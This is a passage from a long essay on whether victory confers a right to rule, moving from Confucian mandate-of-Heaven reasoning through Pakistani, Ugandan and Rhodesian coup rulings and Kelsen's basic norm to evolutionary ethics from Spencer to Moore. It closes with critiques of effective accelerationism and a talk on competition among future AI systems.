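odds after the victory = odds before × (chance that a deserving side wins ÷ chance that an undeserving side wins) = 1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.50) = 1.2

Odds of 1.2 to 1 are again about 55 per cent, so someone who thought the rebels were equally likely to be deserving or undeserving should now think them very slightly more likely to be deserving. If scruples make deserving rebels lose more battles, so that they win only 40 per cent of the time, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, and victory becomes evidence against the winner's merit.

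How strongly victory suggests that the winner deserved to rule depends on how much more likely deserving sides are to win than undeserving ones. A list of victories cannot show this. Even for Chinese rebellions, a much narrower case than competition in general, somebody would have to determine which winners and losers were deserving, using a measure other than success. If the observer defines the deserving side as the one that wins, the chances become 100 per cent and zero, and victory looks like perfect proof of merit when it shows only that the winner won.

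Confucians had reason to think that merit helps a contender win, since people support a ruler who treats them well. Lee retells a favourite example from the *Outline and Details*. After the Qin fell, Liu Bang, who later founded the Han, won over its people by keeping his army under strict discipline and abolishing harsh laws. His rival Xiang Yu buried alive two hundred thousand soldiers who had surrendered, and the other warlords turned on him. But Liu Bang also broke a truce that divided the country, attacking Xiang Yu's hungry troops on their march home, as his advisers had suggested. The philosopher Cheng Yi called that advice unrighteous, and Zhu Xi agreed that it was wrong. Generosity and a broken promise both helped Liu Bang win, and his victory does not show which mattered more.

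Mencius said in passage 7B13 that men without benevolence had gained single states but never the whole realm. If that were always true, uniting China would prove a ruler's benevolence. Events refuted the claim within about seventy years of his death, when the Qin conquered every rival. A defender might answer that Heaven had never really chosen the Qin, because it lasted only fifteen years. That makes survival, rather than victory, the sign of Heaven's approval, and the defender has to say in advance how many years are enough.

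The opposite way to defend the doctrine is to count every victory as a sign of Heaven's approval. Five successive dynasties ruled northern China between 907 and 960, and an official named Feng Dao served four of them. Xue Juzheng, an early Song historian who had also served four dynasties, saw nothing wrong with this. According to Ng and Wang, he held that Heaven's intentions are beyond human understanding, but that each change of regime was Heaven's will and serving the new ruler meant submitting to the mandate.

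On Xue Juzheng's view, anyone who took the capital had Heaven's approval, whether or not he deserved to rule. Learning that Heaven had approved a new emperor would therefore leave the odds that he was a good one unchanged. Ouyang Xiu, who despised Feng Dao, concluded that nobody had held the mandate in those fifty-three years. He could say so because he judged rulers by whether they upheld Confucian duties, a test that a victorious general could fail.

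Any such test needs honest information about how rulers behaved, but much of the available information came from the winners. Ng and Wang describe how each new dynasty compiled the history of the one it had replaced, partly to confirm its own right to the throne. If a conqueror would have called the last king a drunkard whether or not he drank, the accusation is another sign that can't be used to judge whether Heaven approved of the conqueror.

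Some officials saw the danger in letting emperors read the records kept about them. In 642 the emperor Taizong, who had reached the throne after killing two of his brothers, asked to see the court diary of his words and actions. In the account that Taiwan Review translates, the official in charge replied that no ruler had ever been allowed to look. When Taizong asked whether he wrote down the bad things too, the official said that it was his job. In 839 a diarist told another emperor that if rulers read the notes, historians would have to distort them and later generations could not trust them. Under the Song dynasty, officials began submitting the diaries to the emperor, and the diaries became much less useful as records of what he had done.

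## Pakistan's courts and the successful coup

Unlike a Chinese court diarist, who could write for later generations, a judge still on the bench after a coup may have only weeks to decide whether someone stays in prison. That decision can depend on whether the new ruler's orders are law. In October 1958, the Supreme Court of Pakistan held that a coup had become lawful by succeeding.

The Supreme Court of Pakistan's *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958) began with a murder charge against a man named Dosso and one other. A district official sent the case to a council of elders, as a colonial regulation allowed. The council found the men guilty, and the official sentenced them to prison. The High Court of West Pakistan sided with the men because only Baluchis and Pathans had to go before such councils, which the judges thought violated the right to equal protection in the 1956 constitution. The state appealed.

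On 7 October, while the appeal was pending, President Iskander Mirza annulled the constitution, dissolved the assemblies and proclaimed martial law, with the army's commander, General Ayub Khan, in charge. In *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, a survey of how courts in former British colonies dealt with coups, Mahmud (1994) thinks Mirza's real motive was to prevent the election due in February 1959. On 10 October, Mirza issued an order that kept the other laws in force but cancelled court orders of the kind Dosso had won, so Dosso would lose the case if Mirza's order was law.

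Chief Justice Muhammad Munir gave the main opinion on 27 October. He wrote that people who try to break a constitution and fail are guilty of treason. If they win and can make the inhabitants conform, the revolution is itself a "law-creating fact", and its legality is judged "by reference to its own success". He called a victorious revolution "an internationally recognised legal method of changing a Constitution". It made no legal difference how the winners took power or whether they acted from patriotism or for "the most sordid of ends". Under his ruling, fundamental rights existed only if the new ruler chose to enact them.

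The Zhou had claimed that their victory showed they deserved to rule. Munir held that victory gives a legal right to rule whatever the winner is like, and he did not claim that Mirza's victory showed he deserved to rule.

Late on the day of the judgment, Ayub Khan's generals visited Mirza and forced him to resign. Some accounts date his fall to 28 October, when the public learned of it. Munir had ruled the new order effective when it was only twenty days old, without citing evidence that people were obeying it. His reasoning applied equally to Ayub Khan, because any right that rests on force passes to the next stronger man, as Rousseau had pointed out.

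### What Kelsen said about revolutions

Munir relied on the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who had asked what makes a rule valid as law. A traffic warden can issue a fine because a by-law permits it. The by-law is valid because a statute allows it, and the statute is valid because Parliament passed it in the way the constitution requires. That constitution may have legally replaced an earlier one, but the chain ends at a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. A lawyer who treats any of these rules as law has to assume that people ought to follow the first constitution. Kelsen called this assumption the *Grundnorm*, or basic norm. *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm* (Rasool, 2019) describes it as the foundation for the validity of all the rules in a legal system. A lawyer can make this assumption without approving of the constitution,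 as an anarchist who teaches tax law would.

Lawyers make this assumption about whichever legal order people generally obey. Lawyers in Paris, for example, no longer advise clients on the edicts of Louis XVI. Legal theorists call this general obedience efficacy, and Kelsen thought that a legal order without it is no longer valid. But he insisted that efficacy is "only the condition of validity, not the validity itself", meaning that obedience alone does not make a legal order valid.

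Munir did have some support in Kelsen's books. Kelsen wrote that lawyers regard a new order as valid if the revolutionaries succeed and people generally conform, and regard a failed attempt as treason. He did not distinguish between a revolution that remakes a society and a coup that replaces a few office-holders. Mahmud also blames Kelsen for obscure writing, such as a remark that, according to legal theory, courts *ought* to decide what sociologists predict they *will* decide.

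Even so, Munir went well beyond Kelsen. Kelsen described what lawyers assume when they treat an order as law, and Munir turned that description into a rule for deciding cases. In 1965, Kelsen denied ever holding the "foolish opinion" that his theory binds judges as laws do. Munir also made success the reason for the new order's validity. Efficacy, in Kelsen's sense, is a fact about how a whole population behaves, which a court can hardly establish in twenty days without evidence.

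A judge is also badly placed to observe efficacy, because a judgment can change it. J. W. Harris, a defender of Kelsen, argued that judges who upheld coups were acting properly as legal scientists, since they had strong evidence that the new regimes would last whatever the courts decided. But the legal philosopher R. W. M. Dias thought that judges in such cases help to create the efficacy they claim to find. If police officers, bank managers and clerks are waiting for a court to tell them who the government is, a ruling in favor of the new regime helps it take control.

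New rulers seem to have understood that winning was not enough. Mahmud describes regimes that forbade the courts to examine their validity but then let them do it anyway, apparently because they wanted the judges' approval.

### Uganda and Rhodesia

Munir's reasoning soon spread to Africa. In February 1966, Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, faced calls for a corruption inquiry. With the army's support, he took over all the powers of government and abolished the constitution. A hastily recalled National Assembly approved a new one in April. That August, the government detained Michael Matovu, a county chief, who argued that the old constitution still protected him.

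The government told the High Court that making a constitution was a political act, which judges could not review. The judges rejected this argument, examined the new constitution and upheld it, and Matovu stayed in detention. They called the position of Kelsen and *Dosso* "irresistible and unassailable". Unlike Munir, they cited evidence that people had accepted the change, but it consisted largely of sworn statements by officials in Obote's government. The judges noted that nobody had contradicted these statements.

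Ian Smith's white minority government declared the British colony of Southern Rhodesia independent on 11 November 1965. Its new constitution dropped the provisions for eventual majority rule. Five days before the declaration, the authorities had lawfully detained Daniel Madzimbamuto under emergency powers that expired in February 1966. Smith's government then kept him in prison under new regulations, and his wife challenged the detention in court.

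The first two judges held that the government was unlawful but upheld the detention anyway, one of them on the ground of necessity. In January 1968, five appeal judges disagreed about almost everything. Two thought the government had become lawful within Rhodesia. Chief Justice Beadle thought it was in control in fact but not yet lawful, because it only seemed likely to stay in control. He would have considered it lawful if it actually was likely to, so a man's liberty depended partly on a political forecast. Justice Fieldsend held that a court created by one constitution could not enforce another. Madzimbamuto won his appeal because the judges found a fault in the regulation under which he was held, but the government issued a new order at once and he never left custody.

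His wife then appealed to the Privy Council in London, the highest court for British colonies. It ruled in 1968 that Smith's government was not lawful for any purpose and that the detention was invalid. The judges reasoned that a usurper cannot be the lawful ruler while the legitimate government is trying to regain control, since otherwise that government would be opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own rights. Britain was still trying, and nobody could be sure whether it would succeed.

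This was less of a rejection of *Dosso* than it looks. The Privy Council did not accept all of Munir's reasoning or the Ugandan court's, but it saw "no reason to disagree with the results", because in those countries no one was still fighting for the old government. Smith lost in London because the lawful government was still contesting his rule.

According to *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (1968), in The Press, the High Court suspended criminal proceedings that August while it waited for judgment in the trial of 32 Africans accused of terrorism, whose lawyers had invoked the London ruling. Beadle soon held, in another case, that Britain would not unseat Smith in the foreseeable future, so the government was lawful and the Privy Council no longer bound the court. Fieldsend had already resigned in March, when the regime cut off appeals to London, and another judge resigned in August.

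Beadle's forecast held for about eleven years. While arguing about whether Britain or Smith would win, the judges said little about the Black majority, whom the new constitution shut out of power. All the judges of Rhodesia's higher courts belonged to the white minority. Efficacy measures whether people obey, so someone who obeys out of fear of the police counts the same as someone who voted for the government. When majority rule came in 1980, Fieldsend became Zimbabwe's first chief justice.

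### After the ruler had fallen

In 1970, Ghana's Court of Appeal became the first court in Mahmud's survey to consider a coup after the regime it produced had ended. A civilian government wanted to dismiss a manager at a state company, and argued that the coup of 1966 had abolished and recreated every public post. The judges were impatient with this argument, and one asked where the new basic norm was and whether he should look for it in "the armoured cars at Burma Camp", an army base.

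Pakistan's Supreme Court reached the same point two years later. General Yahya Khan had taken over when Ayub Khan fell in March 1969, and had abolished another constitution. His regime refused to recognise the results of the 1970 election. Civil war followed, and East Pakistan broke away as Bangladesh. On 20 December 1971, Yahya Khan handed what was left of the country to Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, whose party had won there. Bhutto at first governed under martial law too, and his government detained people under one of Yahya Khan's regulations. Asma Jilani, later known as the human rights lawyer Asma Jahangir, challenged her father's detention.

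In the *Asma Jilani Case* (1972), decided on 20 April, the Supreme Court of Pakistan overruled *Dosso* and held that Yahya Khan had been a usurper. The judges said Kelsen had never taught that a command is law because a powerful man gives it. They also said Munir had misused international law. Other countries' recognition of a state does not settle who is entitled to govern it.

Justice Yaqub Ali tested Munir's rule on Bangladesh, whose government no Pakistani judge wanted to accept. By then Bangladesh had its own courts and civil service, its people obeyed the new order, and many countries had recognised it. If a victorious revolution is a legal way to change a constitution, the courts in West Pakistan should have recognised the Bangladeshi government as lawful. Yaqub Ali thought it obvious that they would not. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks Bangladesh had every right to independence,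 but they would defend that right by pointing to the 1970 election or the Pakistani army's conduct in the war, not to the victory itself.

The court was less clear about what test should replace success. Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman wrote that a revolution becomes valid when the citizens habitually submit to it, but a dictator can meet that test by holding power long enough. Yaqub Ali said that a constitution must express the will of the people, usually through their chosen representatives. He presented this as a reading of Kelsen, though Kelsen's theory contains no such requirement. Rasool complains that Pakistani courts have never read Kelsen consistently, and this applies to the judges who rejected *Dosso* as well as to those who decided it.

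The judges did not call Yahya Khan a usurper until exactly four months after he had stepped down. They took some risk by striking down a regulation that Bhutto's government was still using, but they were not defying the government on the main point. The newspaper Dawn reported that in a later speech welcoming Bhutto to a lawyers' conference, a senior law officer praised the court for overruling *Dosso*. In 1977, another general seized power, and the court agreed to hear a challenge to the coup. Two days later, the general removed Yaqub Ali, who was by then chief justice. The remaining judges upheld the new regime on the ground of necessity.

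Mahmud surveyed eleven territories and found that the courts validated every usurping regime still in power, with one exception. The exception was Nigeria, where the Supreme Court ruled on 24 April 1970 that the military government was only an interim government bound by the constitution. Fifteen days later, the government decreed that any such ruling was void, and the court gave in.

A ruling in a sitting ruler's favour is therefore almost no evidence that he has a right to govern, because the judges would probably have ruled the same way if he had none. Heaven's approval, as the historian Xue Juzheng described it, had the same defect, since Heaven approved of whoever took the capital. Some of the judges may have acted because they thought a compliant court was better than no court, rather than out of cowardice or admiration for the generals. What happened in Nigeria shows how little a court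 could achieve by defying a military government.

Yaqub Ali wrote that a usurper who controls the means of coercion may silence the courts for a time, but that his order remains illegal and he should stand trial for treason once he loses that control. This explains why a judge might keep quiet, but Munir had announced that success made the coup lawful, and the Ugandan judges had repeated his claim.

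Mahmud thinks courts should decline to rule on whether a coup is valid or legitimate, because these are questions for politics and legal theory. A judge who takes this advice is sincerely saying "who am I to judge?" and does not conclude that everyone should accept the winner. The new ruler has to govern without the court's endorsement. But a judge who won't say whether the detention order is law must still either leave Madzimbamuto in his cell or let him out, and either choice treats somebody's orders as binding.

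### Marriages, wills and the case for obedience

Thomas Hobbes gave a better defence of deference than Munir did. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the winners of the English civil war beheaded the king, when many of his readers were wondering whether they could obey the new government with a clear conscience. Hobbes tied legitimacy to protection, because he thought people set up a sovereign to be safe from one another. Once the king's armies were beaten, a royalist who kept fighting was protecting nobody and might bring back the war of all against all that government exists to prevent. Hobbes added that hardly any government had beginnings that could be justified in conscience, so people who insisted on such beginnings would find almost no government they could obey.

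Another reason to recognise some of an unlawful government's acts is that people marry, sell houses, inherit farms and get robbed under any regime. After the American Civil War, the US Supreme Court held that the Confederate states' laws protecting marriage, property and contracts were in general valid, even though an unlawful government had made them, but that acts supporting the rebellion were void. If a court refuses to make this distinction, it harms people who had no part in the usurpation. *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"*, a comment in a Canadian law journal, discusses *Adams v. Adams*, a case that followed the Privy Council's ruling on Rhodesia. In that case, the court refused to recognise a couple's divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office after Rhodesia's declaration of independence.

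Lord Pearce, who dissented in the Privy Council, wanted to prevent this kind of result. He would have recognised a usurper's acts if they were reasonably needed for the orderly running of the country, did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and did not directly help the usurpation or go against the lawful government's policy. He relied on Hugo Grotius, who wrote in the seventeenth century that a usurper's measures may bind people because the rightful ruler, whether a king or the people, would rather have them obeyed for the time being than have no law.

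Grotius said that this force does not come from any right of the usurper, "for no such right exists", and that answers Munir. If a land registry's entries are valid because buyers and sellers need them, they are valid under a just government, an unjust one or a foreign army, so they are no evidence that any of the three is entitled to rule. The same reasoning covers the traffic code but not a decree postponing elections. Judges can stretch it, however. Lord Pearce himself would have upheld Madzimbamuto's detention without trial as necessary for good order. In 1972, the Pakistani judges said they were condoning some of Yahya Khan's acts, not legitimising them, but their list included anything that tended to promote "the good of the people". Mahmud thinks this phrase gave the judges of 1977 the opening they needed.

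Hobbes is harder to answer, because he thinks a promise made out of fear can give a conqueror a full right to rule. But even he derives that right from the promise, not the victory. A captive in chains has promised nothing, owes his captor nothing and may escape if he can. By that test, Smith's government had no right over Madzimbamuto, though it may have had one over a farmer who lived quietly under its protection. Someone who thinks, unlike Hobbes, that a promise made at gunpoint is worthless will say only that the farmer had good reason to obey most of the laws, not that the government had a right to rule him.

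### The African Union's bar on coup leaders

The African Union has tried to make a successful coup count against the winner. Its members adopted the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance in 2007, and it came into force in 2012. The Union suspends a country after a coup or another unconstitutional change of government. Article 25 of the charter also bars the people responsible from standing in the elections held to restore democracy and from holding responsible posts in the state's political institutions. Without that bar, a colonel could seize the treasury, the state broadcaster and the electoral commission, then win an election a few months later. An election can give the winner a right to rule, but hardly when one candidate controls the commission that runs it.

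Events in Madagascar tested the rule in October 2025. After weeks of protests led by young people angry about water and power cuts, part of the army changed sides and President Andry Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October, Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power and suspending several institutions, including the High Constitutional Court. The same day, that court declared the presidency vacant and invited him to act as head of state. The court called for elections within sixty days, but he said the transition could last up to two years. He took his oath before the court on 17 October.

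Madagascar's judges treated the coup as a vacancy that somebody had to fill, rather than repeating Munir's doctrine, although nothing in the constitution lets an army colonel fill a vacant presidency. The effect was much the same, because Randrianirina cited their decision when he denied that there had been a coup. The African Union suspended Madagascar anyway. It did not accept the ruling of a court under a soldier's control as proof that the soldier was entitled to govern, which seems right after Pakistan's experience.

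The bar on candidates has a weaker record. Rajoelina himself first came to power in 2009 with the help of mutinous soldiers, and the same constitutional court approved. Pressure from other African governments helped keep him out of the 2013 election, but he won the next one, in 2018. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema, who led the August 2023 coup, won the April 2025 presidential election with more than 90 per cent of the vote, and the African Union lifted Gabon's suspension within weeks. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya, who seized power in 2021 and promised not to stand, won an election in December 2025 and took office as elected president in January 2026.

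The African Union reacts faster when soldiers have just seized power. In November 2025, officers in Guinea-Bissau took over the day before the results of a presidential election were due, and the Union suspended the country within days. A coup attempt in Benin failed the following month, and the state treated the soldiers behind it as criminals, much as Munir would have expected.

People who cheered the soldiers in Madagascar's capital might object that the rule protects bad presidents. The charter also forbids leaders to rewrite constitutions to avoid being voted out, but the Union has acted much more readily against coup leaders than against presidents who do this. The rule against coups doesn't settle whether a president deserved to stay, but under it, removing him gives the soldiers no claim to his job. The Union has not applied this consistently, but its critics can still cite Article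 25 against Oligui Nguema. Under Munir's rule, they could not have cited any law against him once his coup had succeeded.

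## Natural selection as a judge of values: from Spencer to effective accelerationism

Munir had to rule that Pakistan's coup had succeeded, and another judge might have ruled differently, but natural selection involves no judge. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and the types that leave more descendants become more common. Biologists call this success in leaving descendants in a given environment "fitness". Because natural selection involves no general who could cheat or frighten a judge, it can look like the impartial test that the argument from humility needs. Since Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, people have tried to learn from natural selection which values deserve to win.

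### Spencer's scale of conduct

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made the best-known attempt to base ethics on evolution. In *Good and Bad Conduct*, a chapter of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that people call a thing good when it serves its purpose, such as a knife that cuts, and bad when it doesn't, such as an umbrella that lets in the rain. He applied the same test to conduct, which can keep a person alive, bring up children, and help other people live full lives, or at least not prevent them. Earlier in the book, he had argued that evolution moves towards conduct that does all of this at once, so he concluded that the conduct people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct", and that the conduct they call bad is less evolved.

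He did not mean that whoever survives is good. Seven years earlier, in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution*, Spencer had corrected a critic who wrote about the survival of the "better". He explained that he had chosen "fittest" because what people would call inferiority often helps a species survive. He reasoned that size, strength and intelligence reduce fertility, so a species that can live without them does better to lose them. His example was parasites, many of which descend from more complex animals. He believed there were more species of parasite than of all other animals combined.

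*Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?*, a defence of Spencer against critics who have not read him, treats his "fittest" as a description, not as praise. Spencer did use "more evolved" to rank conduct, by how much life it makes possible for the agent and for others. A tapeworm is very fit for life in a gut, but it ranks low on this scale because it does nothing for the life of its host. The ranking therefore can't be worked out just from knowing which organisms survived.

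Spencer also saw that he was assuming life is worth living. If life is a misfortune, people should blame conduct that prolongs it, and evolution may have been a mistake. He thought optimists and pessimists agree that life is good only if it brings more pleasant than painful feeling. To show that people judge this way, he imagined a world in which cuts and bruises felt pleasant and made people better at their work, and asked whether anyone there would still object to assault. His final standard was therefore happiness. He believed that evolution leads towards it, but if evolution led to misery, he would have had to call the less evolved conduct better.

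### Sumner on competition

William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, drew conclusions about economic policy in *The Challenge of Facts*. (The editor of Sumner (1914), a posthumous collection, dated the essay to the 1880s from its handwriting or style.) He argued that people have to wrest a living from nature, and that they compete with one another when land is scarce. Nature, he wrote, is "entirely neutral" and rewards the fittest. In his view, free people each get a return in proportion to their work, and the only way to change this is to take from those who have done better and give to those who have done worse. Sumner thought the only choice was between liberty, with inequality and the survival of the fittest, and equality without liberty, with the "survival of the unfittest". He believed the first carried society forward and favoured its best members.

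Sumner thought that liberty under law turns a contest of violence into one of industry, skill and thrift, so that the best-trained man wins rather than the one with "the heaviest fist". Liberty Fund (2017), an American publisher of classical liberal texts, cites this passage as evidence that he opposed social Darwinism from his earliest writings. It also points out that people almost always used "social Darwinism" as a label for ideas they disliked, from militarism to laissez-faire, so the label reveals little about what Sumner believed.

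Sumner's distinction between fists and training weakens his argument. The fittest man may be the one who hits hardest in a valley without police, and a careful shopkeeper where there are police and courts. Each is the fittest under the rules he lives by, so Sumner could not use fitness to explain why he preferred the second set of rules. He did have other reasons. He thought that justice meant each person enjoys the fruit of their own labour, and that laws protecting capital would produce a small population living in comfort, while poor relief would produce a large one "sunk in misery".

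These are claims about desert and well-being, and people can dispute them. Sumner admitted that the son of prudent parents has immense advantages, and that a man with capital has immeasurable advantages over a man with none. Someone who inherits a mill and someone who works in it may get very different returns for the same effort, which fits badly with rewards in proportion to work. Sumner could answer that the parents earned the mill and may leave it to whomever they like, but that is an argument about property, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the heir can run a mill.

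Late in life, Sumner (1909) came close to the argument from humility in *The Mores of the Present and the Future*. By "mores" he meant a society's customs and its belief that they promote welfare. Because mores form people from birth, he asked, "How can we rise above them to pass judgment on them?" He thought people could compare their mores with those of other times and places, but could judge their own independently only within narrow limits.

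He then judged his own society freely. He called its desire for equality superstitious and much of its literature an aid to daydreaming. He also asked whether Americans who object to "a steal" think it wrong or merely resent being left out. That question makes sense only if theft is wrong for some reason other than being left out of the proceeds.

### From "fittest" to "best"

About 140 years before Spencer's book, the Scottish philosopher David Hume had described what was missing. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that writers on morality begin by stating what is and is not the case, then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thought it was "of the last consequence". An "ought" expresses something that was not in the earlier statements, so the writer needs to give a reason for it.

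Sumner's premises are that nature gives most to the most energetic, and that redistribution takes some of it away from them. He wants to conclude that legislators ought not to redistribute, but for that he needs another premise, perhaps that legislators ought to do whatever carries society forward. He can add one consistently with Hume's point, but he then has to defend it and say which direction is forward. Spencer does better in this respect, because he stated his premise about pleasure openly and argued for it.

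The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's leading public defender, took up the subject in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in May 1893. He agreed that moral feelings had probably evolved, but immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature "just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution may explain how people came to have both kinds of feeling, he argued, but it gives them no better reason than they had before to prefer one to the other.

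Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" suggests "best", he said, and "best" has a moral flavour, but which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be nothing but lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, though they would be no better than before. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces*, published within days of the lecture, heartily agreed that people should not take their idea of right from physical forces, and questioned whether such forces could properly be said to set an example. Spencer, who coined the phrase, had made much the same point about "fittest" twenty-one years earlier, so Huxley's criticism here applies to people who used the phrase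 less carefully than Spencer did.

Huxley also claimed that a society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process" of struggle and selection, and that it should aim to make as many people as possible fit to survive. This alarmed some contemporaries. The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that humanity might lose a fight with the cosmos. The philosopher Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, remarked that the conclusion sounded like a recantation, coming from the prophet of evolution.

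Huxley can set morality against evolution even if moral feelings evolved. Evolution gave people both the wish to help a stranger and the wish to rob him, and they still need some way of choosing between them. But he went too far when he said that goodness is opposed "in all respects" to whatever brings success in the struggle for existence. A bird that feeds its chicks leaves more descendants than one that abandons them, and animals that hunt together may eat better than those that hunt alone.

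Ten years later, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore examined Spencer's text in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his own *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore observed that Spencer argues at length that certain conduct is more evolved, then announces that he has shown it to have ethical sanction, without supplying the step from one to the other. Moore thought Spencer was under the influence of the "naturalistic fallacy", the mistake of identifying goodness with some natural property, such as being more evolved.

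Moore's general test for this mistake was to ask whether something that fits a proposed definition of "good" is in fact good, and see whether the question stays open. A person can know that some way of behaving is more evolved and still wonder whether it is good, and two people can disagree about it without either misusing a word. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", the question would be as empty as whether a bachelor is unmarried, which nobody who understands English can wonder about.

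Moore added that Spencer's main view was a different one, that pleasure is the only good and evolution the best guide to it. He found a problem with this view too, because Spencer thought more evolved conduct was better if it produced more life and if life was pleasant on balance. Suppose one way of living supports ten people, each with a surplus of 100 units of pleasure over pain, and another supports 500 people with a surplus of one unit each. The second passes Spencer's test, but its total surplus is 500 units, compared with 1,000 for the first. Moore suspected that Spencer still half believed that more life, or more evolution, was good in itself.

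Philosophers have since found a weakness in Moore's test. Before chemists analysed water, people could sensibly wonder whether it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was. An open question therefore shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they might still refer to the same thing. This only partly helps Spencer's followers, because anyone who thinks that goodness and evolutionary success are the same thing would still need evidence, just as chemists needed experiments to find out what water is. Moore himself granted that what is more evolved might also be better, but he asked for proof.

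### A contest in numbers

A small calculation shows what selection responds to. A population has two types, A and B. Type A makes up 1 per cent of the population and grows by 2 per cent a generation. Type B makes up the other 99 per cent and grows by 1 per cent. The ratio of A to B starts at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies it by 1.02 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.0099. After *t* generations:

A ÷ B = (1 ÷ 99) × (1.02 ÷ 1.01)^*t*

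The two types are level when this ratio equals 1, so:

*t* = ln 99 ÷ ln (1.02 ÷ 1.01) ≈ 466

After 100 generations, type A makes up only 2.6 per cent of the population. It reaches half after about 466 generations and 99 per cent after about 933.

The calculation uses two growth rates and a starting share, but no measure of worth. Type A could be a strain of wheat that resists disease or a beetle that eats wheat, and the answer would still be 466 generations. If the climate cools when the two types are equally common, and their growth rates swap, type A will be back at 1 per cent after another 466 generations. Anyone who thinks that A deserved to win would have to accept that its merits changed with the temperature.

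Type B has not done badly in the ordinary sense. If there is room for everyone, its numbers grow about a hundredfold in 466 generations. Its share falls because A grows faster, and A threatens B's survival only if food or space runs short.

### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose supporters want technology, and artificial intelligence in particular, to advance as fast as possible. They look for guidance in physics as well as biology. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from "dissipative adaptation", an idea taken from the physicist Jeremy England. Roughly, when energy flows through matter, the matter may settle into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. From this, e/acc supporters infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more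 free energy and converts it to entropy, after which the energy can no longer do work.

They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this process. Companies and states compete for resources, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation to grow and find more energy. Its supporters have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and some of them expect intelligence to move to other materials in order to reach the stars. (The computer scientist Richard Sutton, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the economist Robin Hanson are also associated with a willingness to see AI systems succeed humans.)

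The theorems behind this idea compare how likely a process is with how likely it is to run in reverse. For example, an egg breaking on the floor gives off a little heat, and this is enormously more likely than the broken egg putting itself back together. The theorems do not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, so the bias towards larger civilisations would need a further argument.

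Even if physicists found that argument, it would show only that the universe has a tendency. Calling the tendency a will would be a figure of speech, and people would still have to ask whether to go along with it. A reader who commented on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that gives her family no reason to leave the cancer untreated.

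Supporters of e/acc also accuse regulators of slowing progress. If regulators can do that, following the thermodynamic tendency is a choice, and it needs a reason. Supporters do have reasons, but not from thermodynamics. They want to spread "the light of consciousness" beyond the solar system. They also tell worried readers that "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but not conscious, would lose to conscious ones. If winning were all that mattered, nobody would need this reassurance, because a future of victorious zombies would be as good as any other.

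Supporters of e/acc also cite, as scientific support, the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members' fitness differs. They conclude that a society should keep its variety high, and that heavy regulation is a mistake because it reduces variety.

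Fisher himself claimed only that the rate at which natural selection increases average fitness equals, at any moment, the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. He left out the effects of a changing environment, which includes rivals, predators and overcrowding. These can lower average fitness as fast as selection raises it, so the theorem does not imply that populations get fitter over time.

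Types A and B illustrate the theorem. As A spreads, the average growth rate rises from 1.01 per cent towards 2 per cent. It rises about twenty-five times faster when the two types are equally common than at the start, because the variance is then at its highest, and it stops rising once B's share is close to zero. The theorem applies equally to the wheat, the beetles and a tumour. A tumour becomes resistant to a drug sooner if its cells differ more in how well they survive the drug and pass those differences on when they divide, so an oncologist who understands Fisher's theorem will want *less* variance. Whether variety is desirable depends on whether one wants the population to succeed, which the theorem cannot settle.

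The notes also contain a better argument, which doesn't depend on physics or on Fisher. Information gets lost as it moves up a hierarchy, and planners rely on simple models of a complicated society, so many separate experiments may find better uses for a new technology than one central plan. That may well be true, but a better use in this sense is one that benefits somebody, and a product can spread widely without benefiting its users.

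### Does competition breed good values?

A more careful defender of competition argues that it tends to produce winners whose values most people would approve of anyway, not that winners are good because they won. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a case for this in a December 2025 talk in San Diego about a future with perhaps trillions of competing AI systems and no single one in control.

Millidge was responding to a fear, popularised by the blogger Scott Alexander, that fierce competition will eliminate everything that doesn't help someone compete, including love, art and kindness. His first example was plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the many others. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent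 selection.

He then argued that competition produced human values. People who form a group can beat individuals who fight one another, so a tendency to cooperate helps people survive. On his account, affection and friendship evolved because they hold such groups together. Anger and envy are useful too, because they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies later developed these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism. If he is right, Huxley was wrong to think that goodness and success always conflict.

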